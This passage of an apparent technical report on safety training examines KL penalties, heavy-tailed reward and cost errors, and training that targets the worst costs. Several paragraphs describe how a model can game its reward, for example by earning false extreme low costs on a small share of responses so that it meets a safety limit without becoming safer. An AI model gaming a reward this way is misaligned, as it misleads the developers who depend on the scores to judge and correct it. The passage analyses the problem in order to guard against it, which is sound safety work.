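If the chance of a reward above t were e^(−t), the same two changes would each add about 10 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 10. The penalty would then grow as fast as the gain. The theorem proves that models with high average reward and low KL divergence exist when the tail is heavy, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think weakly penalized training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence.

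They measured the tails of two open reward models by having each score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, also scored 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except for Starling's rewards on random tokens, which were ambiguous. A search for sequences with extreme rewards also found little to exploit. A model that produced the best sequence it found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13.

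This is reassuring about ordinary outputs of these two models, but a sample of 16,000 can't show much about one output in a billion. A light-tailed reward also suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can lead to good outcomes if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, but they think real errors are not independent of quality. If large errors occur only on mediocre responses, for example, selecting for extreme rewards selects mediocre responses even when every tail is light.

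In the preference games of Horwitz and colleagues, the payoff is a probability, so it can't have a heavy tail. Their 2026 theory adds two conditions for focusing on bad outcomes. First, the KL penalty must be strong enough to outweigh a distortion that the risk measure introduces, or their proof that training converges to a single solution no longer applies. Second, the data required for their accuracy guarantee grows, all else equal, with the inverse square of the share of outcomes training focuses on. Focusing on the worst 10% requires 100 times as much data as using all outcomes, and focusing on the worst 1% requires 10,000 times as much. These requirements are upper bounds, so less data may be enough in practice.

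### Light-tailed scores and heavy-tailed harm

The theorem on KL penalties concerns the score's tail on its own scale, because training maximizes the score itself. If that tail is light, the KL penalty isn't vulnerable to this particular failure. Harm may still have a heavy tail, depending on the harm function.

The two questions also concern opposite ends of the cost scale. The worst harms should have the highest costs, but training rewards low costs, so the errors it can exploit are harmful outputs whose costs are far too low. Suppose a model learns to get a false cost of −1,000 on 1% of its responses. Its average cost falls by about 10, which is enough to meet a limit of −10 without making any other response safer. RAD with equal weights has the same weakness. The CVaR of the worst 10% hardly changes, because extremely low costs are not in that group. Training on the worst costs has this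 advantage even if the scores are a poor measure of the size of harms.

Capping the scores would also prevent this exploit, but Kwa and colleagues warn against it when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Their example is a stock-trading agent whose capped reward gives it no reason to avoid a huge loss. Similarly, if high costs were capped, training would penalize a catastrophic answer no more than one just bad enough to reach the cap.

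A developer can set a lower limit on costs and leave the high end uncapped. Converting costs into anchored harm does this automatically, because harm can't be less than zero, however low the cost. The upper tail can still be heavy, in which case a single output may dominate the average of a training batch. If ξ is 1 or more, the CVaR of harm is infinite and can't be used as a training target.

### When training on the worst costs helps

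Training against the tail can be justified even if the cost model's scores are inexact. If the model ranks outputs correctly, and training lowers the highest costs without raising any other quantile, then it reduces harm under every harm function that increases with cost. It needs no new labels, and in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, even the version that lets users choose how large a share of outputs counts as the worst took only about 8% longer to train. A developer who waited for a calibrated harm scale would give up these gains for years.

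But the training data must contain enough severe outputs. If one output in 10,000 is severe, severe outputs make up at most one in 1,000 of the worst tenth, and training will mostly reduce rudeness. In the earlier red-team sample, where 5% of outputs were severe, they could make up half of the worst tenth. The developer doesn't have to weight severe outputs back down to their real frequency for training, as they would for measurement.

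The cost model also has to detect severe outputs and rank them better than chance, which the held-out test in the previous section can check. After training, the developer should use specialists or an independently trained judge to compare all the quantiles with those of the original model and see whether any part of the tail got worse.

Suppose a system produces 100 severe outputs per million, and the cost model gives high costs to 90 of them and low costs to the other 10. If training eliminates only the 90, the rate of severe outputs falls to 10 per million. Training would have to make the unrecognized kind ten times as common to cancel that gain. But the cost model no longer scores any output as severe, so a tail fitted to its scores would be far too light. To find the remaining 10, the developer needs specialists, new red-team prompts or incident records.
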